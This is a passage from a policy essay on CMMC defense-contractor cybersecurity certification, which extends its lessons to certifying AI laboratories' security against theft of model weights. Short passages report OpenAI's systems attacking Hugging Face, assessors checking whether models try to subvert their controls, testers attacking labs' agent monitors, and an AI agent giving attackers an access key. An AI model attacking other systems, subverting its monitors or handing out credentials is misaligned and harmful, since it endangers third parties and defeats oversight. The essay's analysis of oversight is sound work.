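Random assignment would stop contractors from shopping around for an assessor. It would also end price competition and might send an assessor who knows office software to a factory full of old machine tools. The DoD could reduce these problems by drawing at random from a short list of suitable firms.

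Central payment would require the DoD or the Cyber AB to collect contractors' fees and pass them on to assessors. At $31,000 each, the 2,599 assessments projected for the first year of Phase 2 would have brought in about $81 million. Most of that would not be new spending, but someone would have to set the fee. Setting it too low would encourage hurried work, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

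Random re-checks look like the most practical place to start. One a year for each C3PAO would mean about 110, slightly more than DIBCAC's full capacity if each were a complete assessment. DIBCAC could instead retest a handful of the requirements that companies most often fail, much as the checkers in Gujarat repeated individual readings. It would have to do this within a few weeks of the original assessment, before the network changed much, and without telling the C3PAO in advance which clients it would visit.

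Having DIBCAC recheck a random sample of 100 certificates would also supply the missing measurement. If it disagreed with the C3PAO's result in 20 of them, the disagreement rate for all certificates would probably be between 12 and 28 percent. That is precise enough to tell a sound program from a bad one, although it would reveal little about any individual firm. The DoD can already send DIBCAC to inspect certified contractors, so it could begin these checks without amending the program rule.

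## What a certificate shows about security

If DIBCAC rechecked 100 certificates and agreed with every one, the DoD would know that C3PAOs were applying the 110 requirements correctly, but it wouldn't know whether the certified companies had become harder to hack.

A certificate could be taken as evidence for three different claims: that a company met the requirements on the day of the assessment, that it still meets them, and that it would withstand a particular attacker. A manufacturer might pass in March 2027, and then in June 2028 an administrator might switch off multi-factor authentication for a supplier's account and forget to turn it back on. The company would no longer meet the requirements, although it did when it was assessed. Even if it met every requirement throughout, hackers might still get in through a flaw in the firewall that the firewall's maker hasn't discovered.

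| Claim | Level 2 (C3PAO) | Level 3 (DIBCAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the requirements on the day | Good evidence, for the systems in scope | Good evidence, for 24 more requirements |
| Still meets them | Weak evidence, mostly the company's own word | Somewhat better, since the company must monitor its network around the clock |
| Would withstand a given attacker | Indirect evidence | Stronger but still indirect evidence |

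Even the evidence for the first claim has exceptions. A company with a conditional status has known gaps, and assessors review some equipment only on paper. Under the definition in eCFR, though, assessors also determine whether security measures operate as intended and produce the desired outcome "with respect to meeting the security requirements". That last phrase means they judge success against the standard, regardless of what hackers can actually do.

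Level 3 comes closest to supporting the third claim, because the yearly penetration test gives the company some direct evidence of how well its defenses resist an attack. But the rule only requires the company to carry out the test and doesn't set a result that the network must achieve. The testers also have far less time than a foreign intelligence service.

### A check at one point in time

Kirsten Davies told a conference in September 2026 that "compliance doesn't equal security," Harper reported. She described compliance as a check at one point in time and said that cybersecurity has to keep pace with the threat. If a safeguard fails unnoticed at a random moment in a certificate's three-year term, it will be 18 months on average before an assessor has a chance to find the problem.

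Defenders of CMMC can reply that the program also addresses the time between assessments. If the official who signs the yearly affirmation has someone check compliance, the average wait between a lapse and the next check falls to six months. The DoD's 2025 contracting rule also ties a "current" status to having no changes in compliance (Federal Register, 2025), so a company that stops meeting a requirement may lose that status long before its certificate expires. A significant change to the network calls for a new assessment, and many of the 110 requirements are continuing tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities.

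This is a fair reply, but most of these duties depend on the company noticing its own failures. The administrator who forgot about the supplier's account won't mention it to the official who signs the affirmation. Continuous monitoring would be more likely to catch it.

Davies's criticism applies at least as strongly to the self-assessments that the DoD kept, which are also checks at one point in time but are not done by an outsider. She hasn't said what will replace them. She promised "no spoilers" at the conference, according to GovCIO Media's *DOW CIO Says There is ‘Work to Do’ on CMMC*.

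### Manufacturing equipment

Davies also complains that CMMC protects data but not production lines. This complaint concerns operational technology, which is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as a computer-controlled milling machine.

A factory could meet every CMMC requirement and still lose weeks of production to an attack. For example, criminals could lock the computers that run its milling machines and demand a ransom. The factory might then make no missile parts for three weeks, even though the criminals stole no drawings.

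Hive Systems, itself a C3PAO, concedes the point but calls it a decision about scope more than a gap, because NIST built SP 800-171 to protect confidentiality. For example, the standard requires companies to keep any backup copies of CUI confidential, but it doesn't require them to make backups. A factory without backups could get a perfect score and still struggle to recover from the attack.

Protecting information was also the program's stated purpose, and the first goal the DoD listed for the revised CMMC was to "safeguard sensitive information", according to the Federal Register (2024). Davies therefore faults the program for not doing something the DoD never designed it to do. She may still be right that the DoD needs it done. In its request for information, the DoD asked how to improve "operational resilience against cyber-attacks", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026).

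The current rule covers manufacturing equipment, but mainly to protect the information on it. Hive Systems explains that even at Level 2, companies must protect the equipment, for instance by locking the room or separating the machines from the rest of the network. At Level 3, a company must either bring the equipment under the enhanced requirements or put it on a separate network built for that purpose, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. Separation can also stop ransomware from spreading from an office computer to the machines, so measures that protect information may also help keep a factory running.

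### What a narrow scope leaves out

A manufacturer that keeps its military drawings on a separate network for 12 of its 80 employees can get a certificate for that network alone. The assessor has no reason to examine the office systems outside it, which may hold the company's payroll, order book, and designs for commercial customers. Hackers who got into those systems could stop the company from delivering anything, including its defense orders.

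CUI can also end up outside the boundary. An engineer in a hurry might photograph a drawing and email it from an ordinary account. The rule accepts logical as well as physical separation between networks, so the boundary may consist of firewall settings, and a later mistake in those settings could expose the drawings.

Confining CUI to a small network is still sensible, because protecting 12 people's computers well costs less than protecting 80 people's, and hackers have fewer ways in. But a customer will learn little from the certificate about whether the manufacturer could keep working through an attack.

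### An older edition of the standard

CMMC still uses Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, which dates from February 2020, with updates from January 2021. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024. It has 97 requirements instead of 110, but it isn't easier to meet, because NIST combined many of the old requirements and added new ones. Defense Daily's *New Cybersecurity Certification for Defense Contractors Gets Underway* notes that Revision 3 introduces new families of controls, one of which deals with supply chain risk.

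That addition matters for attacks that arrive through a trusted supplier. Suppose hackers break into a software company and hide malicious code in its next update. A contractor that installs the update promptly, as good practice requires, lets the hackers in. Revision 2 has no family of requirements on supply chain risk, although CMMC Level 3 includes two such requirements.

The CMMC program rule names Revision 2 and its date, so a new edition from NIST doesn't automatically change CMMC. A federal agency that makes an outside document part of a regulation has to specify the edition. This keeps companies' legal duties from changing whenever NIST revises a document, but it also means the DoD must amend the rule to adopt a new edition. The DoD said in 2024 that it would make such updates through "the appropriate rulemaking process", in a passage quoted in NIST's database of standards cited in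 regulations.

To adopt Revision 3, the DoD would have to update the edition number in the rule, the reference to the 2018 guide that contains the 320 assessment objectives, the points assigned to individual requirements, and the list of requirements that companies may not defer. Updating the training and exam materials could then take up to a year, officials from the Cyber AB and its training organization told GAO.

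The last overhaul of the program rule took 35 months from announcement to publication. If the DoD started again in December 2026 and took as long, it would finish in November 2029. Assessors might then not be ready to use Revision 3 until late 2030, when it would be more than six years old. A rule that changed only the standard should be faster, although Summit 7's *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026) predicts that the DoD can't complete new rulemaking before the 2028 election.

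Hive Systems says Revision 2 remains in place only because of a DoD waiver. That may be true of the older contract clause, but the CMMC rule itself specifies Revision 2, so ending the waiver wouldn't change what assessors check. Hive Systems also expects a coming rule for all federal agencies to require Revision 3. If it is right, a company might have to meet Revision 3 for a civilian agency and prove compliance with Revision 2 to the DoD.

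Contractors struggle most with multi-factor authentication and validated encryption, both of which Revision 2 already requires, so the age of the standard is probably not the most urgent problem.

### Evidence on breaches

Compliance is useful even though it isn't the same as security. Multi-factor authentication stops many attacks that rely on a stolen password, so a company that uses it should be safer than one that doesn't. Data is needed to show how much safer certification makes contractors overall, a question GAO raised in 2021, before the DoD had put CMMC into any contract.

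GAO found that the DoD had no outcome-oriented measures for the program, such as reduced risk to sensitive information. It warned that without them, the DoD would have trouble judging how much CMMC was improving contractors' cybersecurity. The DoD agreed to GAO's recommendation to develop some. In March 2023, the CMMC program office wrote a plan to match anonymized assessment results to the NIST standards and use the results to help judge how effective specific standards were. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, and its March 2026 report still describes it as implemented.

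"Implemented" here means that the DoD had a plan. C3PAOs didn't begin certification assessments until almost two years later, and GAO's 2026 report gives no results from the plan. Assessment data alone also can't answer the question. The data might show that a third of companies fail the encryption requirement at first, but to find out whether encryption prevents theft, the DoD would also need to know which companies hackers had stolen data from. If the program office removes the companies' names before anyone matches the two sets of records, the DoD won't be able to find out.

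In July 2026, the DoD asked contractors which controls reduce risk, as the law blog Byte Back (2026) also reported. The 2023 plan was meant to help answer a similar question with data.

Neither Davies nor the main defenders of certification seem to have cited a breach rate for certified contractors, a comparison with uncertified ones, or insurance data. The DoD or insurers may have such figures unpublished. The public case for certification rests mostly on evidence that contractors fail to meet the requirements, plus a few anecdotes, such as the DIBCAC director's story about a company that contained an incident soon after an inspection.

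Insurance claims would help only in part. Ransomware is expensive for the victim, so it tends to produce a claim. But if a foreign government copies a company's drawings, the company may lose no money and never notice. Claims data could therefore show that certified companies suffer fewer shutdowns without revealing much about espionage, the main threat CMMC is supposed to address.

### A comparison that would settle it

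The DoD already has much of the necessary data, because it records companies' CMMC statuses and requires contractors to report cyber incidents. But comparing incident reports from certified and uncertified companies could make certification look more or less effective than it is. Well-run companies probably sought certificates first, and they would have had fewer breaches anyway. Certified companies are also better at detecting intrusions, so they may report more even if they suffer fewer.

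A lottery would solve the first problem. C3PAOs can't assess every contractor at once, so the DoD would have to restart certification in stages anyway. It could randomly choose half of 8,000 contractors that handle similar CUI to go first. At the 405 assessments a month that Summit 7 estimated, assessing those 4,000 would take about ten months. The DoD would then follow both halves for two years before requiring certificates from the rest. All 8,000 would still have to meet the 110 requirements and assess themselves, so the difference between the halves would show what outside certification adds. The DoD would have to keep counting companies that failed or left the defense market in their original half. Otherwise the certified half would look better just because its weakest members had dropped out.

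To solve the second problem, the DoD needs a measure that doesn't depend on the victim noticing the attack. The National Security Agency's free services for contractors already include scans of their internet-facing systems and automated penetration tests. GAO reports that in August 2025 more than 1,300 participants were using the scans and more than 500 were using the penetration tests. The agency could offer the same tests to a random sample from each half and compare how far the tests get. The DoD could also count stolen files that investigators trace to a particular company.

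The study would have to be large because serious breaches are fairly rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of uncertified contractors have one each year. If certification cut that rate in half, a one-year study would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If certification cut it only to 4 percent, the study would need about 6,700 in each group. Following 4,000 companies in each group for two years would provide roughly enough data to detect even the smaller effect.

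The DoD could get a rougher answer within months from the 2,000 or so companies that already have certificates. It could match each one with an uncertified company that has a similar size, type of work and self-reported score, and have the National Security Agency test both. It would be encouraging if the certified companies did much better, although that might only mean that the more careful companies had chosen to get certified.

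## Outside certification of AI laboratories' security

AI laboratories, like defense suppliers, have unclassified information that foreign governments would like to steal. Six large AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor how safe their models are. But apparently nobody has the job of certifying that a laboratory could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. If the government or the industry wanted such a program, CMMC would be an obvious template.

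### What a laboratory has to protect

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and computing them is slow and expensive. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training and without the laboratory's safeguards. Weights are computer files, so a laboratory can at least list where it keeps them. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected laboratories to confine them to data centers.

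Research secrets are harder to locate. They include techniques and design know-how, such as a cheaper way to train a model. The research organization RAND calls them algorithmic insights. According to its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief can pick some up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The paper identifies 44 ways to attack them, in nine categories.

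A laboratory could keep its weights on a small separate network, as some contractors do with their CUI. To protect research secrets, it would have to draw the boundary around most of its researchers, their chat messages and their meeting rooms.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. These levels depend on the most capable attacker a laboratory could probably stop, while CMMC's depend on how sensitive the information is.

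| Level | Attacker the laboratory could probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
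| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The 2024 report identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND also suggested safeguards for each level but called them preliminary, and it didn't set up a body to check them.

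People who work on AI security still use the levels. In July 2026, RAND proposed five matching levels for research secrets. RAND calls that framework descriptive, meaning that it is for judging how much protection would stop a given attacker and doesn't tell any laboratory which level to reach. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now in its first revision, begins to turn the top level into requirements for data centers.

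There seems to be no official certificate for any of the five levels. A laboratory that says it has reached SL3 is therefore much like a contractor that reports a score of 110 to the DoD. The claim may be true, but it rests on the company's own assessment.

### Why CMMC Level 2 would not be enough

Even within CMMC, Level 2 was never meant to protect against the most capable state attackers. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for that purpose.

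A foreign intelligence service could pay a laboratory engineer to copy a model's weights. If the engineer has passed a background check, uses multi-factor authentication and has permission to open the files, the laboratory could meet every Level 2 requirement on access and still lose the weights. To stop the theft, it might need a system that doesn't let any one person copy the weights, or one that limits how much data can leave the data center, neither of which Level 2 requires.

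CMMC's pass mark is also too low for AI laboratories. A contractor can hold a conditional Level 2 status with 22 small gaps, which may be tolerable when the attacker is a criminal trying thousands of companies. But an attacker with years to target a single laboratory needs only one gap that leads to the model weights.

Level 3 is closer to what a laboratory needs because it requires round-the-clock monitoring and yearly penetration tests. However, the DoD designed it to protect information about weapons programs at ordinary defense companies, and nobody appears to have worked out which of RAND's levels it corresponds to. It might be a reasonable minimum for a laboratory, but it would be a mistake to treat it as proof of SL5.

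### Section 1513 and the link to CMMC

Congress has already connected AI security to CMMC. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the DoD to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. The DoD must then add the framework to its procurement rules and CMMC, making the framework binding on contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026).

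The act became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1513 also requires the DoD to weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The DoD raised a similar issue when it complained about CMMC seven months later.

Congress expected the DoD's plan for the framework, including a timetable and the resources needed, in June 2026, according to the compliance firm OSIbeyond. A related review under section 1512, on how the DoD secures its AI systems, was due by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. As of early December, the DoD does not appear to have published the framework or proposed a rule to add it to CMMC.

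The July suspension makes the section weaker than Congress probably intended. If the DoD added AI requirements to CMMC now, its program managers could still ask only for self-assessments, so laboratories would gain new duties without any outside check. In 2025, the Justice Department settled with defense contractors that had accepted security terms without complying. The law firm Freshfields expects AI contractors to face similar enforcement, though a settlement can't recover stolen model weights or drawings.

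Section 1513 also covers only AI that the DoD acquires, so a laboratory with no defense business would have no duties under it. A laboratory that does sell a model to the DoD might be developing a more capable one that the framework does not cover.

### What outside assessors do at the laboratories now

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord had no deadlines until December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new dates. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

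The White House says the controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. This mainly concerns models breaking into other systems, so an auditor could do everything the accord asks without checking whether a thief could break into the laboratory.

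Anthropic has the most extensive arrangement so far. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrow pieces of confidential information, but it can't veto a report. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

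One of the others is the consulting firm Accenture, which will test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as their developers intend (alignment). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic admits pooled or government money would be better but says neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

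OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessments of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

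Critics say OpenAI gave its assessors less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none of them could read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company picked credible partners but agrees that it fell short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

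The SAFE AI Act, a congressional discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

| Arrangement | Does it cover security against theft? | Who pays | Who controls publication |
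|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Yes, for AI the DoD acquires | The contractor, at least at first | The DoD, which does not publish CMMC results |
| White House accord | Not expressly, since the auditors monitor model safety | The company | Not settled, and no public report is among the deadlines |
| METR at Anthropic | Mostly no, since it assesses risks from models | Apparently METR's own donors | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
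| Accenture at Anthropic | No, it covers models and safeguards | Anthropic | No agreed standard for reporting |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No, they cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Apparently OpenAI, for some of them | The assessors, though OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Mainly models and what they do | Presumably the government | Presumably the government |

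The entry for payment at OpenAI is based on *OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus* (Dobler, 2026), a German article that discusses which of the four assessors are paid.

The right to publish can also be more limited in practice than it seems. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it had to leave out.

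A laboratory would have an even better excuse for redacting a security audit, because the most informative evidence is a list of ways to break in. The public could reasonably expect to learn little beyond the grade, scope and date, though that would still be more than it learns under CMMC.

### The case for private auditors

Private auditors can start without waiting for Congress. They can also pay more than the government does, which helps them compete with the laboratories for the staff they need.

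Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies because tests of a finished model come too late. Its example is the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the final version that outsiders would normally test. Many risks also depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself.

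Apollo Research was writing about models' behavior, and it isn't a neutral judge because it wants to do this work. But the argument probably applies even better to security. An auditor who works in the building for four months has a chance to see whether engineers follow the policy on copying weights when a deadline is close, which the auditor can't learn by reading the policy.

The main objection is that a company can dismiss private auditors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many social ties to the people it would be checking. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to step aside.

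METR has also acknowledged subtler pressures. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several companies, METR said it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and this approach is reasonable for a researcher who relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. A certifier can't work this way, because it has to say which companies passed.

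### The case for government inspectors

Government inspectors wouldn't need a laboratory's goodwill if a law gave them access. They may also know things that private auditors don't. An intelligence agency that watches foreign hackers can tell an inspector which methods the hackers are using now, while a private firm might read about them a year later.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, called in 2025 for a national effort to reach the top security level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote that the threats ranged from sophisticated state hackers to weaker attackers who would increasingly use AI. A laboratory probably can't defend itself against a billion-dollar state operation with only what it can buy, so a government role at that level seems hard to avoid.

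The government also has conflicts of interest. The DoD wants to buy AI quickly, and it has already suspended certification once to speed up supply. Its inspectors could come under pressure to pass a laboratory if the department depends on that laboratory's next model. Laboratories would also worry about who else in the government might read their secrets. An inspection body outside the DoD would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would take time to build and would compete for the same few experts.

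### The case for attack tests, and the Cathedral intrusion

A third option is to hire people to attack the laboratory and see how far they get. An attack by the security startup Cathedral in October 2026 showed what such a test can find, though Anthropic hadn't agreed to how it was done. Cathedral's researchers said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

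Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said the intruders had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Either account may be incomplete, because Cathedral is a startup that can gain customers from a dramatic story, and Anthropic has an interest in playing the intrusion down.

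A checklist might have missed the path that Cathedral's agents found through several systems. An assessor could confirm that Anthropic keeps a list of outside software, reviews its suppliers and limits who can log in, and mark each item as met. Each safeguard along such a path can look adequate alone, so only someone who tries the whole path can find out what an attacker could reach.

The case also shows why a certificate's scope matters. One covering only the weights would probably have left out these business systems, and it would have remained accurate after the intrusion. It is less clear whether research secrets were at risk. If Cathedral's agents did reach internal messages, they were in one of the places where RAND says such secrets are found, even without access to any source code.

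Invited testers have also found new vulnerabilities. In March 2026, one METR employee found several after spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its own AI agents. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, attacked OpenAI's monitoring and found others. Both tests dealt with misbehaving agents rather than foreign spies, but such findings from only one or two people are a good argument for more of this work.

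A failed test attack is much weaker evidence about a laboratory's security than a successful one. If a team has a 20 percent chance of reaching the model weights on each attempt, five attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), and the laboratory might conclude that it is safe. A foreign intelligence service can also keep trying for years, bribe people and break into buildings, which a hired team usually can't do. Attack tests therefore work best alongside an audit, which can find missing safeguards that the testers missed.

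### Fewer companies, scarcer experts

The number of assessors CMMC needed was discouraging because about 80,000 contractors required assessments. The accord has six signatories. If a team of ten spent three months a year at each, the work would take 180 person-months a year, or 15 people working full time. Including other laboratories and data center operators might raise the total to a few dozen people.

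Money shouldn't be the obstacle either. Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend $2 billion over five years. That averages $400 million a year, enough to pay the assessor's fee, as estimated by the DoD, for about 12,900 small defense contractors.

The difficulty is finding the right few dozen people. The definition of SL5 assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, and an assessor has to understand such attackers well enough to judge a defense against them. Most people who can do that probably work for intelligence agencies or the laboratories. A training course and exam like CMMC's won't produce many of them.

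### Auditors with three clients

Auditors' independence would be harder to protect than in CMMC. An average C3PAO has 18 clients, so by the earlier rough estimate, bending the rules for one of them stops being profitable once the chance of being caught and removed exceeds 1 in 18. If two auditing firms shared the six companies in the accord, each would have three clients. The chance of being caught would then have to exceed 1 in 3, and no one checks CMMC assessments nearly that often.

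CMMC's ban on assessing recent consulting clients would help, and OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But a rule about consulting wouldn't address Accenture being a major customer of the company it evaluates, or developers giving METR free computing time.

The remedy that worked in Gujarat was to pay auditors from a central fund and have researchers assign them at random. This would be much easier to copy for AI laboratories than for defense contractors, because the fund would need about six contributors instead of tens of thousands, and Anthropic already says it would prefer pooled funding. Random assignment is less promising, since there may be only two or three qualified firms. Letting the fund choose the auditor and having a second team repeat part of every audit would probably be enough.

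### Keeping the assessors secure

A firm that audits several laboratories would know where each of them is weakest. Thieves might then find it easier to rob the auditor.

METR's experience suggests this is a practical problem. The nonprofit takes security seriously. METR (2026) explained in February that it uses codenames for unreleased models, limits each model's outputs to the researchers evaluating it, and has outside experts review its defenses. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which is based on a common commercial audit of whether a company has suitable controls in place on a given date.

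A month later, attackers stole one of METR's access keys. According to METR (2026), a researcher had put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server, and a bug in it switched off the login check. The attackers asked an AI agent on the server for the key, and the agent gave it to them. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of a developer's publicly available models. METR didn't notice at first because it was used to heavy usage and strange error messages.

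In May, a different campaign probed METR's public systems, possibly in search of access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher reported the flaw. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it, and it believes they took no sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead and reduced what it exposes to the internet.

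METR deserves credit for publishing all this, and the losses were small. But a security auditor would hold details of a lab's defenses, which would be more useful to a thief than the information about model behavior that METR mostly held.

CMMC protects the evidence used in assessments better than the AI arrangements do so far. An aspiring C3PAO must meet all 110 requirements before it can assess anyone, and contractors keep their own evidence. Requiring auditors to match an AI laboratory's security would be fair in principle, but hardly any auditing firm could meet SL4. It would be more realistic to keep the evidence, notes and draft report inside the laboratory, on equipment the laboratory secures but can't secretly alter. OpenAI's protocols go part of the way by providing for a secure environment on site. Auditors would still remember what they saw, so they would also need vetting at least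 as strict as the background investigation for CMMC assessors.

### Government assessors for the top tier

CMMC reserves assessments at its highest level for DIBCAC, a government body. This arrangement suits AI better than defense manufacturing, because a government team could visit every leading AI laboratory each year.

Private auditors could check everything up to SL3, where the attackers are criminals and insiders and commercial expertise is good. The government would take over at SL4 and SL5. Its team would need people from the intelligence agencies and permission to attack as well as inspect. DIBCAC would be the wrong team because its assessors check networks against written requirements.

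This would also copy a weakness of Level 3, where DIBCAC relies heavily on the C3PAO's earlier findings. If the private audit of a laboratory was careless, the government team could spend weeks testing advanced defenses while a basic flaw remained the easiest way in. With so few laboratories, the government could recheck the basic defenses each time. Appeals should go to a different body from the one that made the assessment, which CMMC doesn't provide for at Level 3.

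### Standards that go out of date

The CMMC rule names one edition of one NIST standard, so assessors still use requirements from 2020. A fixed list would become outdated much faster for AI laboratories. In METR's second incident, the attackers relied heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses, and Cathedral's agents needed less than half a day. Security measures that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may no longer do so.

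RAND's approach could avoid this problem. A law could require a laboratory to withstand a certain class of attacker and leave the list of safeguards to a technical body, which would revise it every few months without a change in the law. The SL5 Standard also calls for data center standards that can be updated.

This approach would make assessments less consistent. CMMC assessors already disagree about some of their 320 written objectives, and "could this laboratory stop 100 professionals for a year?" is a far vaguer question than whether an account locks after several wrong passwords. A company that fails on such a question will dispute the answer. The technical body would have to publish a dated list of minimum safeguards, so that laboratories knew what to build, and let auditors go beyond the list when they could show a working attack.

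### Deadlines before anyone is ready

The DoD set its certification dates before most contractors were ready, and the White House accord may have the same problem on a smaller scale. The companies had to hire an auditor within 28 days of the deadline's announcement. They don't need minimum internal standards for the controls until a month after the hiring deadline, so an auditor who starts on time may have little to measure the company against.

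This is awkward for model safety but probably harmless, since the auditors can use January to learn how the company works. A hard deadline for SL5 would be worse. If no laboratory can meet it, the government must exempt them all or stop their work, and it is unlikely to stop them while urging them to build faster. The laboratories would know this and could delay the expensive changes, much as contractors put off the 110 requirements for years.

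A laboratory also can't reach SL5 in a few months just by spending money, because some of the protection has to be designed into the data center. The requirements therefore need to be known before construction starts. It would make more sense to require SL3 first, with an attack test to confirm it, and to set later dates for the higher levels once someone has shown that a working laboratory can reach them.
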